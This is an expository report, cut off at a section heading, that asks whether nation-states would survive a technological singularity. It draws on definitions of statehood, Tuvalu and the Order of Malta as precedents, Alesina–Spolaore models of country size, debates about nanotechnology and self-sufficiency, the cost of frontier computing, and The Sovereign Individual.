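# Would Nation-States Survive a Technological Singularity?

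## What it would mean for a state to survive a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that society is remade and ordinary forecasts fail. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea, and they have mostly asked what such a period would do to human beings. It also raises the question, for political theory, of whether states would survive or give way to a single world authority or a world without states.

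Whether a state would survive a singularity depends partly on what counts as a state, and sociologists and lawyers use different definitions. They could disagree about a country that kept its flag, its treaties and its seat at the United Nations but governed nobody, or about a community of machine minds that made laws, admitted and expelled members and defended itself but that no government had ever recognised.

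### States, nation-states and state-like entities

Lecturing to students in Munich at the end of the First World War, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, described the state as a body of people who lay claim, with success, to a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over a particular territory. He held that the ends of a state cannot define it; only its characteristic means, force, can do that. Force need not be the usual means, and other people may use it too, but only so far as the state permits. Nor does force keep a state going unaided. Subjects have to regard the rulers' authority as legitimate, whether from tradition, from devotion to a leader or from belief in legal rules, and the rulers need a loyal staff and the material means of administration. (That requirement would look different after a singularity, when machines could supply much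 of the staff.)

Lawyers start instead from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among governments of the Americas. Article 1 lists four qualifications: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under Article 3 a state exists politically whether or not others recognise it, and under Article 4 its rights do not depend on its power to enforce them. For Weber, by contrast, a government that claims the monopoly of force but fails to hold it is not a state. Vijai Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, criticises the four criteria as too rigid for present conditions. The convention also has no article on how a state ceases to be one.

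A state's legal recognition and its ability to govern can diverge for a long time. Rok Spruk (2026), in *Statehood Without Capacity*, models this divergence with two quantities. Recognition capital, $R$, is the stock of diplomatic endorsement and legal acceptance; capacity capital, $K$, is the stock of coercive, fiscal, administrative and legal capability. A polity has what he calls nominal statehood when $R$ meets the threshold for its claim to carry diplomatic weight but $K$ is below the threshold for governing. The gap between them, $G = R - \psi K$ (where $\psi$ is a scaling weight), can persist because outsiders confer recognition, while capacity requires rival local leaders to give up private revenues and armed followings. If either of the two leaders in the model refuses, the polity stays fragmented. Spruk applies the model to Palestine, but the two thresholds are useful more widely,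 since asking whether a state survives means asking separately about $R$ and $K$.

A definition of the state that can serve after a singularity has to drop some of the older requirements. A state, in this report, is an organisation that makes and enforces binding rules over a population or domain and claims the final say on the use of force there. The domain could be a data centre or an orbital habitat. A nation-state is a narrower category, a territorial state whose legitimacy rests on representing a people, or nation. A state-like entity is a wider one, covering any lasting body that sets binding rules for its members, controls entry and exit, and defends itself, even if it has no territory or human members. France is all three. A colony of software minds that guarded its own servers would be a state-like entity, and also a state if it claimed the final say on force there, but it would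 hardly be a nation-state.

### What the word "singularity" covers

The best-known account of the singularity is by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. He thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

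His essay combines some claims that are better kept separate. Carl Shulman (2011) separates them, setting aside accelerating change and the limits of prediction to concentrate on the intelligence explosion. Accelerating change means only that technology and output grow faster and faster. It would strain governments, which legislate slowly, but the actors would be familiar and the history of industrialisation would be some guide.

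Vinge took the mechanism of an intelligence explosion from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Where this loop runs matters politically, because if one laboratory or government reaches this point well before the rest, capability may become concentrated there.

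Vinge called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded", which is a claim about what observers can predict. He described science-fiction writers running into an opaque wall. They had once placed galactic empires beyond it, and now even interplanetary empires seemed to belong there. Read strictly, Vinge's claim would end the inquiry, because if no model of society carries over, nobody can argue that states would last, dissolve or merge. Any argument for survival needs a weaker reading, on which the particulars can't be forecast but a few constraints, such as scarcity, hold for agents of any kind.

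Vinge thought some things about the world after a singularity could be predicted. He expected minds there to communicate at bandwidths far above speech, and to copy, merge and resize parts of themselves. If so, the legal criteria for statehood would be especially hard to apply, because they require a permanent population, and a population has to be countable.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who has written widely on the far future, used the weaker reading when he answered a question on an online discussion list about what might not have changed after a singularity (Sandberg, 1997). He began with the laws of physics. If conservation laws limit resources, he argued, scarcity remains, and with it some kind of economics. He added that in a fast-growing technological society, reproduction can be exponential while resources grow only as $t^2$, the square of the elapsed time. For illustration,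 if the population is $2^t$ and resources are $t^2$, with $t$ in years, there are about 10 claimants for each unit of resources in year 10 and about 2,600 in year 20. Such scarcity does not create states, but it gives the inhabitants something to divide and a reason to care about who enforces the division.

Sandberg then contrasted two outcomes. In a pluralist singularity, diversity grows exponentially because ideas spread, mutate and compete ever faster. In a uniform singularity, somebody becomes a superintelligence and turns the solar system into food. He thought the values present at the time would set the later course, especially in the uniform case. Only the pluralist outcome leaves several units that could be states. The uniform one is an extreme form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

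The argument about states assumes that a singularity will happen. Vinge allowed that it might not. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, machines might never catch up and the runaway would never start. He did not think governments could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets it first. But Shulman cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who notes that humanity may choose to slow and manage the technology to reduce the risk. Shulman also raises thetendency that works against this, an arms race, since a lead in AI could give a state overwhelming military superiority. On either account, today's states help to decide how a singularity arrives, whether or not they survive it.

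### Three senses of survival

Saying that a state survived a singularity might mean any of three things. It might mean legal continuity, where the same legal person persists, with its name, treaties and debts. It might mean continuity of kind, where territorial states representing peoples still exist, though perhaps not the ones now on the map. Or it might mean continuity of function, where some body still makes binding rules, controls membership and provides defence, but nobody in 2026 would have called it a country. These three can vary independently. When Czechoslovakia dissolved at the end of 1992, for example, its legal existence ended, but two states of the same kind replaced it.

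Weber might have objected to using continuity of function as the test of a state's survival, because he refused to define the state by its purposes. The objection has some force against a broad list of functions that includes schools, pensions and roads, but less against rule-making, control of membership and defence. Those three are closer to means than to ends, and they are the features that make an entity state-like.

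What it means for a state to survive also depends on how long it has to last. Sandberg (2001) remarked that nations have generally outlived people, and wondered whether longer lives would change that. Long-lived citizens might hold a nation together, but faster and more fluid social ties might pull it apart. He advised keeping two nationalities. Differences in the speed of thought complicate the comparison further. Vinge imagined a mind running a million times faster than its keepers. Such a mind would experience one calendar year under a government as a million years, far longer than any state has existed.

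Some existing bodies already show how something can survive in one sense but not another. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of low-lying atolls, may lose its land to the sea. Under section 2 of its constitution, reproduced in the Constitute Project's *Tuvalu 2023* (2023), the state "shall remain in perpetuity" whatever climate change or other causes do to its physical territory. The same section defines the country's area by baseline coordinates, so its boundaries need not follow a retreating shoreline. Milla Vaha, in *Indigenous values in international law and politics*, describes the policy as combining Indigenous values with an innovative reading of existing international law.

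A country cannot settle its own standing by announcing it, though, so other governments' reactions matter. Later in 2023, Pacific Islands Forum leaders endorsed a declaration that their members' statehood would continue, with its rights and duties, as the former foreign minister Simon Kofe recounted in Islands Business' *A significant contribution to international law on statehood*. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, partly supported that position. In paragraph 363, the judges took the view that an existing state's loss of one of its constituent elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its ...".

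That sentence supports Tuvalu's claim without granting it. Advisory opinions are not binding, and "not necessarily" leaves room for cases in which statehood does lapse. Participants in the proceedings had wanted a strong presumption that a state continues even after it has lost all its territory and the sea has displaced its people. A commentary on Verfassungsblog points out that the judges wrote of one missing element without naming it. A commentator writing for Columbia Law School regretted that the court offered no reasoning, but read the sentence as general agreement with a May 2025 report by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's historic nod to self-determination and climate change impacts*, the judges' separate opinions suggest disagreement over how to analyse statehood and sea-level rise, and Vice-President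 Sebutinde wanted a fuller treatment of self-determination.

So Tuvalu has a respectable case for legal continuity, but it would struggle to function as a state. With the atolls under water, it would have no territory in which to hold a monopoly of force, and most of its citizens would presumably live under laws that another government enforced. In Spruk's terms, its recognition would stay high while its capacity dwindled.

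The Order of Malta has been in something like that position for more than two centuries. This Catholic religious order ruled Rhodes and then, from 1530, Malta, until Napoleon expelled it in 1798. The French, then the British, and finally a Maltese republic took over governing the island, but the Order kept its international legal personality. It is now based in Rome, issues passports, holds observer status at the United Nations and exchanges ambassadors with more than a hundred states. It sets rules for its members and decides whom to admit, but it relies on Italy for protection, so it does not qualify even as a state-like entity.

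The pattern is reversed in the European Union. Its 27 member countries are still legally states, and still nation-states, but they have moved much of their rule-making to common institutions, whose law takes precedence over national law in the fields the treaties cover. The transfer is partial. The Union's founding treaty leaves national security solely to each member, and any member may leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. The Union is therefore not a superstate, which is a state formed above other states with final authority over them.

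Tuvalu and the Order of Malta are limited precedents because each keeps its legal standing through the choice of other governments, whose own position is secure, to keep treating it as a legal person. A singularity would put every government's position in doubt at once, and there might be nobody left whose recognition mattered. To avoid assuming its own conclusion, an argument that states would survive has to show that bounded, rule-making bodies would still do some work better than the alternatives.

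### The argument in outline

The case for continuity of function runs as follows.

1. Some fixed costs stay worth sharing. A defence system or a body of law costs much the same to set up for a thousand members as for a million, so a larger group pays less per member.
2. Members differ in what they want, so no single community suits all of them.
3. Autonomous entities must limit their connections, because open channels expose them to manipulation, theft and attack.
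4. So bounded, rule-making units remain plausible: large enough to spread their costs, numerous enough to suit different members, and closed enough to control what comes in.

This argument is a reconstruction from several authors, who wrote for different purposes and would not all have accepted its conclusion. The point about fixed costs comes from the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, whose model shows large countries benefiting from economies of scale in public services. Thousand Nations' blog post *The long tail and the size of nations* (2010) summarises their work but is hostile to big territorial governments. It cites Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, who argued in 1961 that different public goods work best at different scales. If they were right, shared costs favour organisations of some size, but not necessarily one organisation that does everything.

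The claim about differing members comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Ralf Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains that Nozick defended a minimal state as a setting for many utopias. Max Ramsahoye's *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (2026) revisits that vision with advanced AI in mind. The 1997 message hints at a reason for limited connections. In it, Sandberg expected self-replicating ideas to flourish wherever communications were dense, and mentioned the predatory, intelligent ones in a Gregory Benford novel. An entity that such ideas could infect would have good reason to be careful about its links.

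The closest thing to a single early statement is an exchange on a discussion list in December 2001. Sandberg (2001) proposed a "federation of communities" under a constitution as short and simple as possible, which would guarantee the rights of people and communities and leave each community's internal structure alone. He thought large states were unlikely to divide themselves voluntarily, and expected the system to grow out of small new states and quasi-independent zones. He wanted the opposite of firmer superstates, and complained that the European Union was making its members more alike instead of making it easier for them to deal with one another. In a second message, he said communities would join for trade, the movement of people, mutual protection and the reputation that comes with keeping the rules. Violators would face penalties or expulsion, and free emigration, inspections and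 whistleblowers would expose violations. Sandberg (2002) linked the idea to Nozick's utopia a couple of months later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied that the dangerous community would never apply to join. It would settle its own cluster of asteroids and do as it pleased there, so expulsion would be no threat to it. Until Sandberg said what the federation would do about such a community, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote, he was "simply postulating a singleton scenario without the singleton". Sandberg also wanted institutions that adapt as people learn, but Yudkowsky answered that where a single failure could be final, the system has to work the first time.

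Sandberg recommended a design that people could begin on in the near future, but he did not claim that it would survive a singularity. His case relies little on shared fixed costs. His federation is meant to make movement and trade easier, and he does not argue that its members would need to restrict either. The four steps are therefore a reconstruction, not his own argument. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to them, since many communities may make their own rules only because something stronger lets them.

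The conclusion is therefore only that this is "plausible". All three premises could be true and a singleton could still arise, spread the fixed costs over everyone, permit a variety of communities and police the links between them. The premises provide continuing reasons for bounded units to exist, contrary to the assumption that intelligence or abundance would remove every such reason. These reasons apply to state-like entities in general. No step of the argument refers to territory, a nation or human beings, so it could be correct even if every present-day country had disappeared.

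## Economies of scale and the size of political units

Economists have worked out the first premise, that some fixed costs stay worth sharing, more precisely than the other two. In *On the Number and Size of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore (1997) tried to explain borders by asking how many countries there should be and how many there would be if people could vote on it. In their model, a large country spreads the cost of its government over many taxpayers, while a small one can have a government that suits its members.

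### The model

In one model, the world's population is spread evenly along a line of length 1, and each country is a segment of that line. Each country has one government, which supplies a single public good (a bundle of laws, courts, defence and so on) at a cost $k$, however many people it serves. A person at distance $l$ from the government gets a benefit of $g(1 - al)$, where $g$ is the benefit to someone right beside it and $a$ is the rate at which the benefit falls with distance.

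Distance represents differences in policy preferences as well as geography, so people far from the capital also want different policies from the ones made there. They cannot opt out of those policies because public goods are non-rival, so one citizen's use of a law or an army leaves just as much for others. Spolaore (2012) notes in *The Economics of Political Borders* that non-rivalry makes public goods cheaper per head in a large country, but also makes disagreement about them hard to settle because everyone has to live with the same version.

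Now let there be $N$ countries of equal size. Each is $1/N$ long, with its government in the middle, where the median voter lives. The most remote citizens are $1/(2N)$ from the government and the average citizen is half as far away, $1/(4N)$, so the average loss to distance is $ga/(4N)$. The governments together cost $Nk$. With the world's population set to 1, the total cost of having $N$ countries is

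$$C(N) = \frac{ga}{4N} + Nk.$$

More countries reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, at $-ga/(4N^2) + k = 0$, which gives

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{ga}{4k}}.$$

For example, if $ga = 400k$, the best number of countries is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. People then lose $10k$ to distance and pay $10k$ for governments. These two amounts are always equal at the best number.

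Voters would choose more countries than that. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, give a proof that compares $N$ countries with $N + 1$, on the rule that a border change needs a majority in every country it affects. One more country raises everybody's tax by $k$. It also brings governments closer to people, by $1/(4N(N+1))$ on average. But the median voter's gain in each country is twice the average, $1/(2N(N+1))$, and the median voter decides. Leaving aside war, which they also model, voting leads to

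$$N_{\text{vote}} = \sqrt{\frac{ga}{2k}},$$

or about 1.4 times the best number. With $ga = 400k$ it is about 14.

To see where the excess comes from, suppose that a single country with $ga = 6k$ votes on whether to split in two. Splitting would raise everyone's tax from $k$ to $2k$. Governments would sit at the quarter points of the line instead of the middle, so the half of the population nearest the two ends would each be a quarter of the line closer to a government, which is worth $1.5k$ to them. They vote for the split, and enough of their neighbours join them to make 58% of the population. People near the old capital lose. The split passes even though the average gain from shorter distances is only $0.75k$, which is less than the extra tax.

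The waste is fairly small, since fourteen countries cost about $21k$ and ten cost $20k$. In principle, the people near the capital could pay the people near the border to stay. Spolaore explains that such payments are rare because nobody can easily measure how much a region dislikes its government, the centre may break its promise once the border is settled, and poor regions might end up paying rich ones. An outside guarantor can help hold the centre to its promise. He cites a 1971 treaty in which Italy promised Austria more autonomy for the German-speaking province of Bolzano, with disputes to go to the International Court of Justice.

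Rulers, who have drawn more borders than voters have, tend to make countries too large. In Spolaore's account, a ruler who merges three regions pays for one government instead of three and keeps the difference. The ruler needs to satisfy only the people whose support keeps the regime in power, and if they make up less than half the population, the ruler prefers countries that are too large. A singularity could reduce that share to much less than half, because rulers with machine soldiers and officials would need hardly anyone's consent and could ignore the drawbacks of distance from the government.

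### What happens when the fixed cost falls

The model's forecast depends on the ratio of $ga$ to $k$, so it is easy to see what cheaper government would do.

| Fixed cost of a government | $ga/k$ | Best number of countries | Number under voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 4 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Starting case | 400 | 10 | about 14 |
| 100 times lower | 40,000 | 100 | about 141 |
| 1 million times lower | 400 million | 10,000 | about 14,100 |

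As $k$ approaches zero, the best political unit shrinks towards a single person. If machines could draft the laws, judge the disputes, keep the accounts and patrol the borders for almost nothing, the economists' reasoning implies that the state would dissolve. This is a serious problem for the first premise, which holds only if a singularity leaves some fixed cost in place.

The best number of countries grows only with the square root of the fall in $k$, the fixed cost of government. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that today's 190 or so countries were the best number for eight billion people. If the fixed cost fell a millionfold and nothing else changed, the best number would be 190,000 countries with about 42,000 people each. After a billionfold fall, each country would still have about 1,300 people. The cost would have to fall by a factor of about 1,800 trillion before each country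 had only one person.

Population also affects the number and size of countries. If the number of minds grew a hundredfold, as it might if minds could copy themselves, more taxpayers would share the cost of each government. There would be ten times as many countries, each with ten times as many members.

A singularity would also change $a$, the rate at which distance reduces the benefit people get from their government. Minds that could redesign themselves might come to differ far more than people do, which would favour small units. Or a government might become able to tailor its services to each member, in which case distance would matter little and one state could serve everybody. Preferences already change over time. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, observes that religion once shaped borders in the Low Countries, where language and economics now matter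 more, and that governments deliberately make their populations more alike. Both $k$ and $a$ could fall steeply, and the model does not determine which would fall faster.

There is evidence for both forces. Small countries have larger governments relative to their economies, as the sharing of fixed costs would predict. For the other force, Spolaore cites a study of Africa by Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, which found that ethnic groups divided by colonial borders have suffered longer and more destructive political violence. He also cites work by Hayashi, Nishikawa and Weese, who found that Japan has too many municipalities for efficiency, which is some evidence of the predicted excess.

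The link between cheap government and small countries is less certain. Staal (2006), in *Country size and publicly provided goods*, objects that the model gives government the same cost and benefit whatever the size of the country. In 17 industrial countries, public spending rose from 10.7% of national income around 1870 to 45.6% in 1996. If that is read as a rise in $k$, the model predicts fewer countries, but the number rose over the twentieth century. In Staal's version, large countries spend more and get more for it, and a general rise in spending makes countries smaller, because people care more about the character of a government that does so much. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, lets voters choose the amount of spending and finds that countries can then be too small or too large, depending on how easily private goods can replace public ones. These results are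 a reason to distrust the exact numbers in the table, but sharing costs remains a force that holds countries together.

### Trade and the size of countries

A large country also benefits from a large internal market, which allows more specialisation, but trade gives small countries access to larger markets too. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, point out that a country's market is confined to its own borders only if it doesn't trade at all. Under completely free trade, a country's size would not affect the size of its market. Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 inhabitants, had the highest income per head in the world in 2000, and Singapore, with 3 million, had the fastest growth in income per head between 1960 and 1990. Of the five most populous countries, only the United States was rich.

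Even without tariffs, people trade much more within countries than across borders. The reasons, which economists only partly understand, include different currencies, languages and legal standards, and the difficulty of enforcing contracts abroad. Still, the statistics are consistent with the theory that size raises incomes more in closed economies than in open ones. Spolaore adds that two different worlds could each sustain themselves. In one, countries are large and closed, and each trait reinforces the other. In the other, many small countries depend on foreign markets and so have a strong interest in keeping them open.

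Freer trade has not always coincided with smaller countries. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, count 125 sovereign states in 1820 and only 54 in 1914, although trade expanded enormously in between. Trade then collapsed, and the number rose to 76 by 1949. Trade has boomed again since 1950, but this time the number of states has risen, to more than 190.

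Their explanation starts from the cost of a border. Let $\tau$ be the share of goods that people trade over long distances, and let $\beta$ measure the loss when a shipment crosses a border. Removing a border is then worth $\tau\beta$, which increases as more goods enter trade. Two countries can remove their border by merging, which puts everyone under the same economic rules and the same rules on cultural matters such as language and schooling, or they can form an economic union and keep their own cultural rules. A union costs more to run because it needs a second level of government.

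On this account, globalisation first enlarges countries and then shrinks them. While trade is limited, merging is cheaper than adding a second level of government, so countries grow. As they grow, more of their citizens live under cultural rules they dislike. Eventually the second level becomes worth its cost, and the large countries break up into small ones inside a wide economic union. The European Union and the World Trade Organization belong to this later stage.

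The model fits history less closely than it appears to from the numbers. Historians disagree about which nineteenth-century polities to count, and many that vanished were conquered by colonial powers, whereas in the basic model localities freely sign contracts with each other. Gancia and colleagues address conquest by adding great powers that can wage war. In this version, empires appear at an intermediate stage of globalisation and collapse when a world economic union makes them obsolete.

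If almost everything of value after a singularity were a design or a computation that could travel anywhere, $\tau$ would be close to 1. If the pattern also continued, the later stage would apply, and there would be many small units with their own ways of life under economic rules that covered all or most of them. This layered arrangement would fit the view of Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren that different public goods work best at different scales. The prediction assumes that the small units would still want to trade.

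### Self-sufficiency and the division of labour

In September 1996, on an online discussion list, Dan Clemmensen argued that molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles objects from atoms, would make it cheaper to produce almost anything on the spot than to ship it from a central factory. A household would need only a design, some matter and some energy. Designs would become freely available, matter would be "literally dirt-cheap", and improved solar collectors would supply the energy. He concluded that there would be no energy industry, transport of goods, construction, manufacturing or agriculture, and little banking, since most banking supports commerce. Anyone could leave the world economy and live lavishly by the standards of the day.

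The economist Robin Hanson replied within hours, denying that differences in the efficiency of physical production drive the modern economy, which also has to invent products, retool for them and market them. He argued that if the population exploded, for instance because people had copied their minds into computers, there might not be enough land and sunlight for everyone to be self-sufficient. Others might also not respect the property of people who dropped out of the economy if their military technology had fallen behind. Even a life that was lavish by the standards of 1996 could be poor compared with the lives of those who stayed in. Hanson added that anyone could already live as a mountain man, and that this would not be a bad life by historical standards.

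In his reply, Clemmensen agreed that people who dropped out would be poorer than the mainstream, but thought nanotechnology would make the gap much smaller. His case against trade was that transport needs infrastructure, whose upkeep has to be recovered from the goods it carries, whereas a machine that can build its own tools loses little by making a single item. He suggested that people might invent and market things informally, as cooks exchange recipes. He set aside the point about undefended property as politics rather than economics, but conceded that nanotechnology could let a government impose whatever it wanted on a population. He also admitted that without a working example both men had only opinions.

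The next day Hanson said that, as far as he knew, production, including its labour, made up about 15% of American output. He thought good free designs might spread eventually, but private ones could be so much better that people would pay for them. He also argued that the feedback by which nanotechnology improves itself did not imply that the change would be fast, because designing, testing and tuning take time. Within the week, in *One NanoDream, Deconstructed*, he listed what a self-sufficient household's machine would have to do: break down generic material from its surroundings, scan an object's atomic structure, plan how to build a copy, retool itself, build with few errors, and repair or replace itself. Clemmensen then said only that anyone who wished could drop out, and that he did not know what percentage would.

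Hanson later turned his side of the dispute into a general criticism of futurists. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argued that they underrate how much people depend on one another, perhaps because human minds evolved in small tribes that supplied nearly all their own needs. Modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labour. Places specialise, specialists who work near each other improve faster, and the gains far exceed the cost of moving goods. New technology makes small isolated groups more capable, but it does the same for small connected groups, which stay well ahead. Nanotechnology by itself would lower only the cost of the physical capital used in manufacturing, about 5% of output. Lowering the rest would take complete automation, which would require far more advanced artificial intelligence than existed then.

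The essay has aged most on that last condition. Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single module that could pass for a human in conversation. But general-purpose models came first, and by 2026 they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. One large obstacle to Clemmensen's household factory is therefore much smaller than it looked. Hanson's economic argument has held up better, because those models depend on chips, power plants and data that no household, and hardly any country, could supply alone. His later chapter in *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology II* allows for a middle course. When transport is costly, production should move to general-purpose plants near each customer, but "general" is a matter of degree, and a plant might make most consumer goods or just most kinds of mattress.

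A reader commenting on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson reposted parts of the essay, raised a case that neither man had discussed. A company such as Google can take what it needs from the rest of the world and keep some of what it builds to itself. It therefore avoids the penalty for isolation, but its private tools can still improve one another without being available to anyone else.

Large countries would lose one of their advantages in either scenario, because households would hardly need a market in Clemmensen's and a small community could reach the world market by trading in Hanson's. Neither scenario gives anyone an economic reason to live in a country of a hundred million people. Hanson's would need more law, since a worldwide division of labour depends on enforceable contracts between strangers. Clemmensen's self-sufficient households would have few contracts to enforce, though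 they could still fight over land and sunlight.

### The cost of frontier computing

Computing is the obvious candidate for a fixed cost that grows as intelligence becomes more valuable. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That would be roughly $110 per person if spread over the world's population, but nearly $90 million per person in a country of 10,000. The European Union plans to build on a much smaller scale, with seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, according to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, November 2026).

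Few political units could exist if each had to pay for its own frontier computing, but most users don't need the frontier, and using a model costs far less than developing one. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) compares two of Meta's models on an index of general ability. The smaller model scored 36 and the larger one 44, but the smaller one cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Both scored well below Anthropic's best public model, which scored 65. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. The best of these models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. Once someone has paid the fixed cost of training such a model, communities that share no government with the developer, or with each other, can all use it.

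How much a delay of some months matters depends on the speed of change. A community that is six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but less than 2% if it doubles every month. A lag that a small state could easily tolerate today might leave it helpless during an intelligence explosion. The laboratories also hold stronger models than they release, so the gap between released models understates the real one. Concentrated computing is therefore a reason to expect a few very powerful political units during a fast transition. Once growth slowed and the leaders ran into physical limits, the followers would catch up and this reason would weaken.

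The $895 billion is also a commitment by a private company rather than a government. Anthropic recovers its costs from customers in many countries, and a customer in a tiny state can buy the same service as one in a large state. Production on this scale requires large firms and open trade, but not large political units. A village with a good internet connection could use a frontier model without sharing a legislature, a language or an army with the people who built it.

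The company does depend on political units in other ways. Its data centres are in particular places and need protection, its suppliers have to keep their contracts, and its customers have to pay. If no state guarded the buildings and enforced the agreements, the company would have to do so itself. If it also began to set binding rules for the people and software inside, and to decide who could enter, it would be turning into a state-like entity.

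### Costs that belong to rule-making

So the first premise has to rest on the costs of making and enforcing rules. Spolaore's list of public goods includes courts, police, defence, foreign policy, money, public health and infrastructure. Some of these need a common government less than others. Companies can build power lines and data networks and charge for their use across borders, although someone has to decide who may dig where. Writing law would cost very little once machines could draft and test it, and a new community could copy another's legal code. The cost of enforcement is harder to reduce, because a judgment has little effect unless the loser has to obey it.

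Defence has a peculiarity that makes it more durable than the rest. In Alesina and Spolaore's model of conflict, when citizens of two countries fight over something, the share each side gets depends on its country's defence spending relative to the other's. If every country spends what is best for itself, spending per person comes to

$$\frac{(1-s)\,pe}{2},$$

where $s$ is the country's share of the world population, $p$ is the chance that a dealing between foreigners turns into a conflict, and $e$ is what each person has at stake. The price of weapons does not appear. If weapons become ten times cheaper for everyone, each side can buy ten times as many and nobody's relative position changes. Automation that reduced every other cost of government would leave this one where it was, and greater wealth would raise it by raising the stakes.

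Larger countries pay less per head because fewer of their citizens' dealings are with foreigners. The threat of conflict therefore reduces the number of countries that voters choose, from $\sqrt{ga/2k}$ to $\sqrt{(ga - pe)/2k}$. With $ga = 400k$ and $pe = 200k$, the number falls from about 14 to 10. The two economists used this relation to explain why countries broke up after the Cold War. They warned that their model leaves out alliances, which let a small state rely on a large one for protection.

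Even so, rivalry alone does not favour mid-sized political units. If $k$ goes to zero, the formula still yields an unlimited number of tiny countries when $pe$ is smaller than $ga$, and one country containing everybody when $pe$ is larger. A country with a thousandth of the world's population spends almost the same per head on defence as one with a millionth, so the larger one gains little from its size. Defence supports units in between only if it has a fixed cost of its own, such as a warning system or military research that costs the same regardless of population. Whether individuals could do without states depends partly on whether cheap weapons would remove even that cost.

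Relations between units are another cost, and the model has no term for them. Ten countries form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and a million form about 500 billion. Suppose that each pair needs an understanding about trade, theft and trespass, and that it costs $c$ to negotiate and keep up. The total is then roughly $cN^2/2$. Even if government itself were free, with $k = 0$, the sum of this cost and the loss to distance would be lowest at

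$$N = \left(\frac{ga}{4c}\right)^{1/3}.$$

In the starting case, even if $c$ is only one ten-thousandth of what a government used to cost, the best number of countries is 100, not infinity. Members of a larger unit can share the cost of these dealings, including the cost of vetting outsiders.

The result depends on $c$ staying above zero and on most units having to deal with most others. Remote communities might ignore each other, and machines that negotiate quickly could lower $c$. Standard terms that everyone accepted would lower it further, perhaps enough for very small units to be viable. But standard terms are a public good with a fixed cost, so each member pays less when the body that writes and enforces them is larger. Keeping $c$ low among many small units may therefore depend on a few rules made at a much larger scale.

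## Whether individuals and small groups could do without states

If many small units need common rules to deal with each other cheaply, those rules could come from something other than a state. People could buy law and protection from private firms, as they buy insurance, or let software keep their records and carry out their contracts. In the 1990s some writers expected this to happen soon because they thought computers would stop governments from collecting enough tax or winning wars by sheer size.

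### Untaxable wealth and cheap violence

In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), Davidson, an American investment writer, and Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times* of London, predicted that microprocessors would destroy the nation-state. They opened with a remark by the computer designer Danny Hillis that graphs of population, web addresses and computer memory were soaring towards a singularity just after the turn of the century.

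Their theory was that the costs and rewards of violence determine how large governments grow. Industrial technology favoured large governments. A steel mill or a port could not move, so its owners needed protection and could not avoid taxes, and factories made it easy to deduct income tax from wages. Computers would let people hold wealth as encrypted data and move it to any jurisdiction. Computers would also let a small group of programmers do as much damage as a national army, so size would no longer bring safety. Governments would then have to treat citizens as customers and charge them no more than the service was worth.

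They used compound interest to show how strongly low taxes would attract people. The top 1% of American taxpayers paid an average of about $125,000 a year in federal income tax. Anyone who could invest that sum every year at 10% instead would have, after forty years,

$$125{,}000 \times \frac{1.1^{40} - 1}{0.1} \approx 55 \text{ million dollars.}$$

Davidson and Rees-Mogg took their account of territory from the historian Frederic Lane, who described the control of violence as a natural monopoly on land. One armed group can protect an area more cheaply than several groups fighting over it. But no government had ever held such a monopoly on the open sea, and they thought the same would be true of cyberspace, because it is not a territory. They also compared it to the marches, medieval border regions where two rulers were each too weak to shut the other out. Residents there seldom paid tax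 and could usually choose whose law to obey. Andorra, between France and Spain, is a surviving example, but it kept its independence because it was cold, remote and poor. Cyberspace would be rich, and it would offer a choice of hundreds of jurisdictions, far too many to agree on keeping taxes high.

The book is less anarchic than its title suggests. It argues that societies without any government had lasted only where they were tiny and isolated, and that two protection agencies sending forces to arrest one another would produce something like a civil war. It also acknowledges that governments could still tax consumption or hold rich individuals to ransom. It predicts that small jurisdictions would compete for mobile customers, alongside merchant leagues and armed orders with no fixed territory. So even if the forecast had fully come true, state-like entities would have outlived the nation-state.

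### Law by contract

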